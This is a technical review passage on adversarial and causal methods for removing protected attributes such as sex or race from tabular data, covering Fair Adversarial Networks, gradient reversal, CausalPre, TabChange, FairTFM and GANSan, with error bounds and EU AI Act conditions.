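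The schools data give the opposite result. Errors in the two group averages account for nearly all of the fall in R² from 0.57 to 0.35, so biased labels could in principle explain the whole loss. But the labels are unlikely to be biased here, because the index of economic need is calculated from facts such as whether pupils qualify for state assistance or have lived in temporary housing. If those facts are broadly correct, Rosa made the predictions worse by hiding a real difference in poverty.

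An autoencoder trained without regard to any particular outcome can be expected to cause some loss within groups. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) argue in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* that such methods give up more accuracy than necessary. The paper's measure of association is the highest correlation between any transformation of the table and any transformation of the protected attribute. By this measure, no prediction calculated from a table can be more strongly associated with the attribute than the whole table is, so making the table independent of the attribute is at least as strict as making one set of predictions independent of it.

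Sohn and colleagues instead alter the data to penalise only the association between the predictions and the attribute. In a simulated example, three kinds of downstream model achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness on data altered this way than on data from two methods that equalise the groups' whole distributions. The drawback is that someone must choose the outcome to predict before altering the table.

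### The least error that a zero parity gap allows

Even a perfect method has to accept errors when an outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Let r₀ and r₁ be the two groups' base rates, meaning the shares of people who really have the outcome. If the parity gap is zero, a model predicts the outcome for the same share p of each group. When the predicted share differs from the true share, at least that many predictions must be wrong:

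error rate in group 0 ≥ |r₀ − p|

error rate in group 1 ≥ |r₁ − p|

The distances from p to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so

sum of the two error rates ≥ |r₀ − r₁|

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. It applies to every method and model. In the Adult data, where men are much more likely than women to earn over $50,000, the bound is 0.199. (Zhao and Gordon's own base rates, 0.310 and 0.113, give 0.197.) Among 100 men and 100 women, about 31 men and 11 women are high earners. A model that predicts 20 high earners in each group must be wrong about at least 11 men and 9 women. Choosing a different number only moves errors from one group to the other.

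The overall error rate can hide this. If the model predicts that 31% of each group are high earners, it could be right about every man and wrong about 20% of the women. Women make up about a third of the Adult data, so the overall error rate would be only 6.5%.

If some parity gap remains, the bound falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon compared the bound with practice by training a network to predict income on Adult while a discriminator tried to recover sex from the network's last hidden layer. They varied the weight on the discriminator's part of the loss.

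| Weight on the discriminator | Overall error rate | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, most of the parity gap was gone and the overall error rate had risen by less than one percentage point. The bound there is 0.197 − 0.032 = 0.165, far below the actual sum of 0.295. The ordinary model already made many mistakes, because income is hard to predict from these columns, and getting close to parity added few more. The bound is therefore a minimum for total error but a poor guide to how much accuracy a fairness method will lose. Raising the weight to 50 (last row) added 3.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap, which is a reason not to go that far.

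The same reasoning applies to numerical predictions. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) shows that if predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' average absolute errors must sum to at least the difference between their true averages. The two types of New York school average 0.76 and 0.42 on the index being predicted, a difference of 0.34. If a method had removed the gap in predictions entirely, its predictions would have been off by an average of at least 0.17 for at least one type of school.

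These bounds count any disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error. If two groups reoffend equally often but the police arrest one of them more, a model with no parity gap could still predict reoffending perfectly. If the groups' true outcomes differ, as they probably do for school poverty, a model with no parity gap must get some of those outcomes wrong.

### When the attribute should count

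A zero parity gap may be the wrong aim if some of the attribute's influence is legitimate. Wilkinson and Čevora cite evidence that at certain ages men are up to five times as likely as women to die of coronary heart disease, although the risk over a lifetime is similar. A cardiologist assessing a 50-year-old would want to know the patient's sex, and a model trained on data altered to hide it would lack that information.

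Causal pre-processing tries to remove only the influence that someone has judged unfair. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) gives the example of an employer hiring for manual labour who prefers men regardless of their strength. Strength differs between the sexes on average but is relevant to the work, so the person altering the data labels it "admissible", meaning that it may affect hiring even though sex affects it. Columns that serve only as stand-ins for sex are "inadmissible". The aim, which the paper calls justifiable fairness, is for every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome to pass through at least one admissible column.

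CausalPre, their system, leaves the relationships among all the other columns as they were and changes only how the outcome depends on them:

fair distribution = P(all columns except the outcome) × P(outcome | permitted columns)

The permitted columns are the admissible ones and any that are unrelated to the protected attribute. CausalPre estimates both parts from the data and draws a new table from the estimates. Estimating the first part directly would be infeasible, since 20 columns with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations. CausalPre therefore divides the columns into small overlapping sets that share a lot of information, and draws the values one set at a time. Unlike many earlier causal methods, it does not need a complete diagram of which column causes which.

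In the hiring example, men are still stronger on average in the new table, and an attacker could still use strength to guess a person's sex. Only the hiring decisions change, so the protection covers only the outcome the user named in advance. An analyst who used the same table to predict something else, such as pay, would get no protection.

The formula can also preserve part of the original discrimination through an admissible column. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are strong, and the employer hires 60% of the men and 20% of the women without considering strength. Because most strong applicants are men, 52% of strong applicants get the job, compared with 28% of weak ones. A table repaired by the formula would apply those two rates to both sexes, and so show about 47% of men and 33% of women hired. The gap falls from 40 points to 14, but the remaining 14 points come entirely from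 the employer's preference for men, which now looks like a preference for strength.

Zheng and colleagues' measure of discrimination would not detect this. It compares the odds of a favourable prediction between groups with the same admissible values. By that measure, CausalPre reduced discrimination on Census-KDD, a large census dataset, by 59% to 77%, depending on the type of model trained afterwards, and predictive performance fell by less than 0.7%. Zheng and colleagues left the test records unaltered, as a firm would if it repaired only its training data. These results are not comparable with Rosa's, because a model can score perfectly on this measure and still have a large parity gap.

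Someone also has to decide which columns are admissible, and the right choice is often unclear. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of postcodes in lending. A postcode is a proxy for race, but it may also indicate that the town's only large factory is about to close. Treating postcodes as inadmissible discards both kinds of information.

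LatentPre, a system by Zheng and colleagues, adds a hidden variable to represent the useful information in the inadmissible columns. They assume that this variable affects both those columns and the outcome, and that it is independent of the protected attribute. The system alternates between estimating the variable's value for each record and re-estimating how the columns depend on it, until the estimates settle. In their tests, they randomly relabelled some useful columns as inadmissible. LatentPre reduced discrimination by 80% on Adult, 46% on COMPAS and 77% on Census-KDD, while predictive performance fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2% respectively.

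The assumption of independence limits what LatentPre can recover. If factory closures mostly affect towns where one racial group lives, the risk of closure is associated with race, and the hidden variable can represent only the part of that risk that is independent of race. The estimation also can't identify what the variable means, so "local economic conditions" is the user's interpretation.

### What EU law allows

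Training a discriminator requires the true values of the protected attribute, which are often among the data that privacy law restricts most. In the European Union, data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them.

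The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to use special categories of personal data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

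The permission is a conditional exception, now set out in Article 4a of the EU AI Act. An organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must protect the data, restrict access to them, and record why it needed them. For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension does not require them to look for bias.

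Two of the conditions in Article 4a complicate adversarial removal. One forbids other parties to receive or access the special-category data. This appears to rule out uploading data on people's race to an outside web tool such as Rosa, but the article leaves open whether a contractor working on the organisation's instructions counts as another party. An organisation that trains the autoencoder on its own computers avoids this problem.

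The other condition requires the organisation to delete the special-category data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. But testers need the true values to train attackers. If someone invents a stronger attack a year later, the organisation may no longer have the data to test its altered table against it.

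## Where the discriminator looks: the hidden code or the output table

In Fair Adversarial Networks, the discriminator receives the rebuilt records, but it could instead receive the hidden code, the list of numbers inside the autoencoder. Edwards and Storkey (2015) described the general design first, in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, and tried both arrangements. They attached the discriminator to the code for personal records and to the output for photographs. Where the discriminator is attached largely determines whether people can read the result.

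### The three-part loss

Their system for personal records has four networks. The encoder turns a record X into a code R, and the decoder rebuilds the record from R. A predictor uses R to guess an outcome Y, such as income, and the discriminator uses R to guess the protected attribute S. One formula covers all four:

L = αC + βD + γE

- C is the distortion, here summed over the columns instead of averaged.
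- D measures the dependence between the code and S. It is the average of ln(probability that the discriminator assigned to the person's true group).
- E is the predictor's cross-entropy.

D is the discriminator's cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises as the discriminator improves. The weights α, β and γ depend on the purpose. Setting γ to 0 removes the need for an outcome and gives the kind of loss Čevora later used. Setting α to 0 suits someone who will make only one kind of prediction.

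Training is a minimax problem:

min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ)

Here φ denotes the discriminator's weights and θ those of the other three networks. Only D depends on φ, so the discriminator maximizes D, while the other networks minimize the whole sum. If the loss were D alone, the encoder could minimize it by giving everyone the same code, so the loss also needs C or E.

The networks take turns, one batch of records each:

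φ ← φ + η∇φL (discriminator)

θ ← θ − η∇θL (encoder, decoder and predictor)

The gradient ∇ is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The discriminator climbs the gradient and the other networks descend it. The paper's pseudo-code mistakenly assigns the discriminator's new weights to the autoencoder and vice versa. Edwards and Storkey do not prove that the alternation converges. They note only that a solution of the minimax problem would be a fixed point, where neither update changes the weights.

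### Keeping the networks in balance

A discriminator that is too strong gives the autoencoder almost no gradient. Let p be the probability it assigns to a person's true group. The discriminator computes p by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, so the slope of ln p with respect to that score is 1 − p. The slope is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. The autoencoder's gradient is multiplied by this slope, so it nearly vanishes when the code leaks the most information about the group.

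A discriminator that is too weak gives the autoencoder a gradient that doesn't help remove the protected attribute. For example, if it predicts the attribute from working hours when the leak is in marital status, the autoencoder will distort the working hours.

Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the discriminator's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the autoencoder's update when that accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%. They found this sometimes helped. On the Adult census data, however, a discriminator that has learned nothing can score 67.5% by always guessing "man", so its accuracy would rarely fall low enough for the autoencoder's update to be skipped. A rule based on the balanced error rate (BER), with limits of 0.1 and 0.4, would avoid this.

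*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) mentions another remedy for the vanishing gradient: computing the autoencoder's gradient from a different cost. One candidate is −ln(1 − p), whose slope is p, so it is 0.99 where the original slope was 0.01. But this cost keeps falling as the discriminator becomes confidently wrong, so the autoencoder can lower it by swapping the sexes instead of hiding them.

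### From the discriminator to the parity gap

Edwards and Storkey also proved a lemma that connects the discriminator's task to unequal decisions. It concerns a class H of yes-or-no classifiers, such as all linear rules or all networks of a certain design. The class must be symmetric, meaning that for every rule it also contains the rule with the opposite answers. The H-divergence measures how well the best rule in the class separates the two groups:

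d = 2 × max over h in H of [P(h = 1 when S = 0) − P(h = 1 when S = 1)]

The lemma states that every classifier in H has a parity gap of at most d/2.

For any classifier in H, the parity gap is the absolute difference between its rates of favourable predictions for the two groups. If the difference is positive when taken in the order used in the formula, it is one of the values over which d takes the maximum. If it is negative, the opposite rule, which is also in H, gives the same value with a positive sign. The maximum is d/2, so the parity gap is at most d/2.

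The relation between BER and the parity gap that Feldman and colleagues used also holds within a single class of rules:

d/2 = 1 − 2 × (lowest BER of any rule in H)

Ganin and colleagues estimate the divergence d in practice as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. When the groups differ in size, ε has to be the balanced error rate. On Adult, always guessing "man" has an ordinary error rate of 0.325, which would give a divergence of 0.70 even though the guess doesn't distinguish the groups at all.

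The lemma requires the best rule in the class, but training produces only one discriminator, which may be far from the best. Its failure therefore does not bound the parity gap.

The bound does not cover downstream models outside H either. In the imaginary firm, women work part-time in the north and full-time in the south, and men do the reverse. The best linear rule can pick out only one of these groups, for example the northern part-timers, who are half the women and none of the men, so d/2 is 0.5 for linear rules. A decision tree could accept the northern part-timers and the southern full-timers, which is every woman and no man, giving a parity gap of 1. Covering all possible classifiers requires a different kind of bound.

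The measured divergence also describes only the records in the sample. Extending it to other people requires an allowance that grows with the flexibility of the class of rules. Under Ganin and colleagues' formula, the allowance for linear rules on 100 columns would add 0.46 to the limit on the parity gap, with 10,000 records from each group and 95% confidence. Because this guarantee is so loose, testing on fresh records is far more informative.

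Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, train the discriminator on the quantity in the lemma, 1 − 2 × BER. They argue that cross-entropy can be a misleading training objective when one group is much larger than the other. On Adult, they report that their loss tended to give the highest accuracy when the remaining parity gap was small, though the advantage was less consistent at larger gaps.

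### The tests on census and hospital records

Edwards and Storkey compared their system with learned fair representations (LFR), a 2013 method by Richard Zemel and colleagues. LFR describes each person by their probability of belonging to each of a few dozen clusters, chosen so that cluster membership reveals nothing about S. In the first test, they predicted income on Adult while hiding sex. In the second, they predicted hospital readmission on the Diabetes data, about 100,000 US hospital records, while hiding whether the patient was Caucasian.

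For each method they drew 100 random settings and chose the one with the best validation score:

score = accuracy − t × parity gap

They varied t from 0 to 3, where a higher t puts more weight on fairness, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. Their system had the higher average test score at every t on both datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t on Adult, and up to a t of about 2 on the hospital records.

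These scores describe the system's own predictor, which was trained together with the encoder. Edwards and Storkey report no new attackers trained on the code, so S may still have been recoverable from it. The tests also provide little evidence about distortion, because α was fixed at 0.05. If each of the 102 columns in their version of Adult had a variance of 1, replacing every column with its average would add only about 5 to the loss. With β at 25, the middle of its range, hiding sex completely could lower the loss by as much as 16.

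In *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, Raff and Sylvester (2018) report that they could not replicate the system's Adult result, which they quote as 82.5% accuracy with a parity gap of 0.001. In Zhao and Gordon's similar experiment, the gap never fell below 0.028. The comparison with LFR is reasonable evidence that the adversarial design was better than the clusters, but the near-zero gap is less certain.

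### Code, table or prediction

An analyst can train a model on a hidden code, but can't use the code to count part-time workers, spot a data-entry error or explain a refusal to an applicant. In *Learning Interpretable Fair Representations*, Wang, Buçinca and Ma (2024) object that such codes are useless for exploration and give no insight beyond the prediction tasks agreed in advance.

If the decoder rebuilds the table from the code alone, the table can't leak more than the code does, because anyone holding the code could run the decoder and attack the result. However, the decoder then can't restore any detail that depends on S. For example, if the code records that a person is married but not their sex, the decoder can't determine whether to output "husband" or "wife".

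Madras and colleagues therefore give the decoder the true value of S along with the code. The decoder can then output "husband" or "wife" correctly even if the code doesn't contain the person's sex. But the rebuilt table reveals everyone's sex, so the owner can share only the code.

One could instead set sex to male for every person when running the decoder. The output table would then reveal no more about sex than the code does, and every "wife" in it would become "husband". In *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018) discuss a similar proposal for photographs and ask who gets to decide that women should become men and not the reverse. They prefer to move both groups to a middle ground.

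Attaching the discriminator to the output avoids the problem. The code may contain S as long as the rebuilt record doesn't reveal it. Edwards and Storkey used this arrangement to remove text from 10,168 photographs of faces, because the recipient would want a picture. The discriminator classified each whole rebuilt image as containing text or not. Training didn't require the same photograph with and without text. The results looked plausible at normal size but showed flaws when enlarged.

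A readable output need not be less accurate or less fair. Quadrianto and colleagues rewrote the Adult records and compared the result with a hidden code from an adversarial system. They measured the difference between men and women in the share of high earners that a model correctly identifies. Logistic regression gave these results:

| Data used | Accuracy | Difference between men and women, in points |
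|---|---|---|
| Original records | 85.1% | 9.2 |
| Rewritten records | 84.2% | 5.6 |
| Hidden code | 81.8% | 5.9 |

The difference of 0.3 points between the last two rows is far smaller than the variation between runs. The placement alone also cannot explain the higher accuracy of the rewritten records, because Quadrianto and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of dependence. Their output had columns, so they could check what had changed. In all ten runs, the method reduced the "wife" category and left race largely the same.

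A discriminator can also receive only the model's final prediction. Madras and colleagues compared this with a discriminator on the code, using insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether a patient was over 70. They trained each encoder once, then used its code to predict ten medical conditions it had not been trained on. With the discriminator on the code, the differences in error rates between age groups were about 20% smaller on average than with a model trained on the original data. This version was the fairest of five on seven of the ten conditions. A discriminator that received only predictions did no better than an ordinary fairness penalty, and neither transferred well to new conditions.

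The better code still leaked information about age. New attackers identified the age group with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the prediction-only version and about 74% for always guessing the majority group. Accuracy is an insensitive measure, so the leakage may be larger than the two-point gap over majority guessing suggests.

### Gradient reversal

With alternating updates, the discriminator and the encoder are trained in separate steps. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) combined these steps in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They wanted to train image classifiers on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, and use them on another, so they sought a code from which a discriminator could not tell the two kinds apart.

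They placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. When data flow forwards, the layer passes the code on unchanged. When gradients flow back, it multiplies them by −λ, where λ sets the strength of the removal. The updates become:

discriminator weights ← weights − η × (gradient of discriminator loss)

encoder weights ← weights − η × (gradient of prediction loss − λ × gradient of discriminator loss)

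If raising a number in the code would help the discriminator, the gradient reversal layer makes training lower that number instead. Standard software can therefore train the whole system as one network. The discriminator can still be too strong or too weak, and the encoder still responds to the current discriminator rather than a fully trained one.

Raff and Sylvester explain why penalising the whole network for every correct guess of S fails to remove S from the code. The network could learn to identify S perfectly and then flip the answer in its last layers. Gradient reversal removes any benefit from flipping the answer because it always trains the discriminator's own layers to guess S correctly.

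Raff and Sylvester's results also show that a model can score well by giving everyone the same prediction. On Adult, their income predictor had 75.4% accuracy, a parity gap of 0.0000 and a perfect score for giving similar people the same prediction. A model that predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000 would score almost the same, since about 75.2% of people in the dataset don't. They kept the version with the smallest parity gap on validation data, a rule that favours constant predictions. An ordinary network had 70.2% accuracy, which is worse than a constant guess. This is a simpler explanation for their model's five-point gain over that network than their suggestion that it might reflect less overfitting.

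The test with two protected attributes is more useful. On the Diabetes data, an ordinary predictor had parity gaps of 0.042 for race and 0.046 for gender. Protecting only race raised the gender gap to 0.071, and protecting only gender raised the race gap to 0.079. The encoder apparently replaced the lost information with other columns linked to the unprotected attribute. Protecting both brought each gap below 0.004, but accuracy fell from 62.9% to 59.8%. The autoencoder version was less consistent, since protecting race slightly reduced the gender gap.

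### TabChange: clearing the code to change the attribute

A decoder that receives S separately is useful for changing S deliberately. One way to test a lending model for discrimination is to submit a man's record, change his sex, and see whether the decision changes. Changing only the sex column can produce an impossible record, such as a woman listed as a husband, so the tester also needs to adjust the columns that depend on sex and leave the rest alone.

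Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, published a system for this in June 2026. It first measures the mutual information between the chosen attribute and each other column. If no value exceeds 0.1, TabChange flips the attribute and changes nothing else. Otherwise it works as follows:

1. An encoder and decoder train to rebuild the records, while a discriminator tries to predict the attribute from the code. The discriminator's loss gives extra weight to rare values, so that always guessing the majority doesn't pay.
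2. Training concentrates on reconstruction for the first few epochs, then gradually increases the weight on hiding the attribute.
3. To change a record, the encoder produces its code and the decoder rebuilds it with the new value of the attribute.

If the old value remained in the code, it would conflict with the new one and cause unnecessary changes. Dahal and Kacker compared TabChange with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), whose code still contains the old value, and with a diffusion model, which adds noise to a record and then removes the noise. A method succeeded on a record if its version followed rules found in the original data and was closer to the original record than the other methods' versions.

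TabChange had the highest success rate in 8 of 11 tests. In five of those eight it had only flipped the attribute, without using the discriminator at all. In the six tests that did use the discriminator, it won three:

| Data | Attribute changed | TabChange | CVAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | Sex | 1.5% | 97.4% | 1.3% |
| Adult | Sex | 63.9% | 32.8% | 4.8% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 3.8% | 11.0% | 85.3% |
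| US labour survey | Sex | 69.5% | 28.6% | 2.3% |
| Synthetic data | Race | 26.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% |
| Synthetic data | Sex | 44.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |

The distances help explain the worst result. Flipping a two-valued attribute alone gives a distance of 1.41, the square root of 2, because each category has its own column of zeros and ones. On the insurance data, TabChange's average distance was 4.52, roughly the same as changing nine other categorical attributes as well. The CVAE's was 2.34, or about two others. TabChange had evidently lost much more information than the person's sex. Dahal and Kacker don't report how well an attacker could recover sex from the code, so it is also unclear how completely it had been removed.

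The threshold of 0.1 has a weakness too, because TabChange applies it to one column at a time. In the imaginary firm, TabChange would find no link between sex and either site or hours, so it would flip a woman who works part-time in the north into a man, although no such man exists. Something similar may have happened on a German credit dataset, where the attributes' strongest links had a mutual information of only 0.04, yet more than half of the flipped records broke the rules.

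The adversarial version was also slow. Changing the sex attribute in the Adult dataset took 46 minutes, nearly all of it training, compared with 18 minutes for the CVAE and less than one for the diffusion model.

### FairTFM: gradient reversal in a pretrained model

All the systems described so far train on the table they are meant to protect. A tabular foundation model trains once, on a huge number of other tables. A user then gives it some rows with known outcomes as context, and it predicts the outcomes of new rows without changing its weights. In August 2026, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues added gradient reversal to such a model in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. With their system, FairTFM, a bank, for example, can mark sex as protected in the context rows and get fairer predictions without retraining.

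FairTFM was trained on 300,000 synthetic tables, each with 150 rows and six columns besides the outcome. For each table, the training program picked a random column as the protected attribute and split its values into groups if they were continuous. It then divided the rows into context rows, which included the outcome and the attribute, and query rows, which omitted both.

The network turns each query row into a code. One branch predicts the outcome from the code, and another, placed after a gradient reversal layer, predicts the protected attribute. This design suits the task because the protected attribute changes from table to table, and training a separate discriminator for each one would take far too long. The network uses the attribute's values in the context rows to determine what to suppress, so the same column can be protected in one table and useful in another.

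Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, one for each combination of five outcomes, three protected attributes and eight states. TabPFNv2.5 is a leading foundation model without fairness training, and FairPFN is an earlier foundation model trained for a causal definition of fairness.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 |
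| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 |

At λ = 0.7, FairTFM matched logistic regression in accuracy, and its parity gap was more than a quarter smaller. It was less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, partly because Kenfack and colleagues used a small network to isolate the effect of the fairness training. The best evidence that gradient reversal caused the improvement is a comparison on ten tasks, where the same small network without that training had nearly the same accuracy as FairTFM at λ = 0.7 but larger gaps.

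FairPFN is slightly better than FairTFM at λ = 25 on both measures in the table. Kenfack and colleagues show that versions of FairTFM saved earlier in training beat FairPFN on both, but a user would need validation data to find them. FairTFM's clearer advantage is that users can choose among trade-offs by changing λ, whereas FairPFN offers only one.

They also trained attackers on the codes, using income data from Alabama. Given one random person from each group, an attacker using the original columns identified which was which 78.3% of the time, averaged over sex, race and age. This fell to 74.6% with codes from the network without fairness training, and to 54.2% with codes from FairTFM at λ = 25, where chance would give 50%. At λ = 0.7, a model using the codes ranked a high earner above a low earner 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the original columns. The 54.2% and 80.5% come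 from different values of λ, so they don't describe the same code.

FairTFM does not produce an altered table. Anyone who runs it needs the original columns, including proxies for the protected attribute, and can also give those columns to an ordinary model.

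## GANSan: keeping records distinct while hiding the attribute

Aïvodji and colleagues published GANSan, short for Generative Adversarial Network Sanitizer, in 2019. The sanitizer is an autoencoder that rewrites the records. Unlike FairTFM, GANSan produces an altered table in the original columns. A person can also run it on a single record, such as their own job application.

### Inputs, output and loss

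The sanitizer takes random noise and a person's whole record, including the protected attribute and the decision an analyst may later want to predict (income, in the Adult data). It returns every column except the protected attribute. Because of the noise, the same record can come out differently each time, which makes it harder to recover the original from an altered record.

GANSan's sanitizer takes the protected attribute as an input, so it can treat the groups differently, for example by lowering men's working hours and raising women's. To do the same, Čevora's autoencoder would first have to infer a person's sex from the other columns. The drawback, as GANSan co-designer Gambs (2022) points out in *Fair mapping*, is that anyone who uses GANSan must supply the protected attribute for every new record.

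Training adjusts the sanitizer to lower this loss:

sanitizer loss = α × (½ − BER) + (1 − α) × reconstruction error

The BER is the discriminator's, so the first term is zero when the discriminator can do no better than guess. The weight α runs from 0, where only reconstruction counts, to 1, where only hiding the attribute counts.

Counting the discriminator's wrong guesses would give training little to work with, because a slight change to a record usually leaves the count the same. Gambs gives a version based on probabilities:

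BER = 1 − ½ × (average probability of "woman" for women + average probability of "man" for men)

A discriminator that gives everybody a 32.5% chance of being a woman has a BER of 1 − ½ × (0.325 + 0.675) = 0.5, as it should. If it gives every woman a 40% chance and every man 35%, it still classifies everyone as a man, but this BER falls to 0.475, which indicates a leak. The leak is larger than that small drop suggests, because an attacker who moved the threshold from 50% to 37.5% would classify everybody correctly.

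Nothing in the loss stops the BER from rising past 0.5, so the sanitizer could lower the loss further by making men's records look like women's and vice versa, instead of hiding sex. GANSan limits this risk by training the discriminator on 50 batches of 100 records for every batch it trains the sanitizer on.

### One profile for everyone

Aïvodji and colleagues first measured the reconstruction error by averaging the absolute or squared error over all the columns. The sanitizer then gave every person the same profile. The average error stayed tolerable because one typical profile is fairly close to most people's. In Adult, for instance, 91% of people have no capital gains and 95% have no capital losses, so writing zero for everyone is nearly always right. Later, they still had to replace the values in those two columns with logarithms to stop the sanitizer from setting them all to zero.

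Their remedy for the identical profiles was to stop averaging. Each column gets its own loss, equal to (1 − α) times the mean absolute error in that column, and the hiding term is one more loss on the list. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The sanitizer alters a batch of 100 records, and the program computes the list of losses.
2. The program takes the losses one at a time. For each, it backpropagates the loss and updates the sanitizer's weights.
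3. The discriminator trains on 50 batches of altered records.

Aïvodji and colleagues explain that each output of the network thereby learns to reconstruct a single column. But the remedy may work simply because it gives reconstruction more weight. When the steps are small, updating on each loss in turn has nearly the same effect as one update on their sum. The sum of the errors in Adult's 14 remaining columns is 14 times their average, so the remedy puts at least 14 times as much weight on reconstruction. Choosing a smaller α with the ordinary error might have worked too, but the paper reports no such comparison. Gambs saw the same collapse in a later system after leaving out the reconstruction loss, which also suggests that the weight matters.

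The separate updates are slow. *Local Data Debiasing for Fairness Based on Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), the journal version of the paper, reports that training on Adult takes just over five hours, compared with ten seconds for the rank-based repair of Feldman and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from GANSan's large discriminator. With smaller networks, training would take about an hour and three quarters.

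### Measuring diversity

The usual measure of distortion is a poor test for collapse, since a typical profile can be close to everyone's. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore also measure how far the altered records are from one another:

diversity = average distance between two people's altered records ÷ √(number of columns)

If all the records are identical, the diversity is zero. For the original Adult data it is 0.29.

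The diversity measure can be high even when the sanitizer has reduced the data to a few stereotyped records. Suppose every column runs from 0 to 1, and a sanitizer gives half the people a record of all zeros and the other half a record of all ones. Half of all pairs are then as far apart as possible, so the diversity is 0.5, well above that of the real data, even though the table has only two distinct records. Counting the distinct records would reveal the problem.

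### Hiding sex in the Adult data

Aïvodji and colleagues divided the Adult data into ten blocks and ran the experiment ten times, each time using eight blocks for training, one for validation and one for testing. They trained each sanitizer for 40 epochs and saved its state after each epoch. To choose among the saved states, they trained three outside attackers: gradient boosting (a combination of many small decision trees), a support vector machine (which looks for a boundary between the groups) and a small neural network. They kept the state closest to a BER of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, where fidelity measures how closely the altered table matches the original.

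This is a sounder way to choose than Čevora's ratchet, which relied on the training loss. Using three kinds of attacker also makes the test less likely to miss the same traces of the attribute that the discriminator missed.

| α | Fidelity | Lowest BER of any attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 1 | 0.15 or less |
| 0 | 0.982 | Not stated |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 or less |
| 0.96 | About 0.95 | About 0.45 |
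| 0.9875 | 0.943 | 0.465 |
| 1 | About 0.88 | 0.5 |

Most of the protection requires only a small loss of fidelity, but the last step from 0.45 to 0.5 requires a much larger one. A user can't set the amount of distortion directly, as a fixed distortion limit would allow, and has to try several values of α.

A fidelity of 0.943 is less impressive than it seems, because a table of identical records could score almost as high. Aïvodji and colleagues list a baseline fidelity of 0.852, and in the later paper Gambs defines such a baseline as the match between the original data and a random permutation of them. If the GANSan baseline comes from shuffling the values within each column, and fidelity is 1 minus the mean squared error, the shuffled table has an error of 0.148. Replacing every value with its column average would halve that error, because the squared difference between two randomly chosen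 values is on average twice the variance. The fidelity would then be about 0.926, slightly below that of the altered table at α = 0.9875 and above that of the one at α = 1.

However, the records stay distinct. Diversity falls by 3.57% when α is 0.2 or less, by about 15% at α = 0.9875, and by 36% in the worst case.

GANSan changes individual values considerably. With α between 0.98 and 1, it changed 10% to 40% of the values in three quarters of the categorical columns. For numerical columns, Aïvodji and colleagues measure relative change by dividing the change by the mean of the old and new values. At α = 0.9875, this was below 0.5 for 80% of records. Changes below 0.5 can still be large, since changing someone's age from 30 to 50 is a relative change of 0.5.

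Gambs rebuilt GANSan in 2022 and tested it again on Adult, where it protected sex less well than Fair Mapping, a newer system whose BER never exceeded 0.33. Gambs had fixed the shape of the networks to favour accurate reconstruction, which may have weakened GANSan's protection. Even so, a BER of 0.45 or more is evidently hard to reproduce.

### German Credit

The second dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants in 21 columns. The protected attribute is whether an applicant is young, with the cutoff at age 25, and 19% of applicants are young. The BER was about 0.33 before any alteration. Aïvodji and colleagues highlight three results: a BER of 0.43 at a fidelity of 0.94, 0.45 at 0.84, and 0.5 at 0.81. In the typical categorical column, values changed in about 10% of records for the first result and about 20% for the other two.

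The paper describes the results as quite similar to those on Adult, but its detailed figures are less favourable. On the test records, the support vector machine's BER rose only from 0.25 to 0.32, even at α = 0.9968. When the whole table was altered, the parity gap for gradient boosting rose from 0.10 to 0.21, and the gaps for the other two classifiers also rose. Each test block contains only about 19 young applicants, so these gaps are very uncertain, but they don't support the paper's statement that GANSan reduced the risk of discrimination here.

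### Four ways to use the altered records

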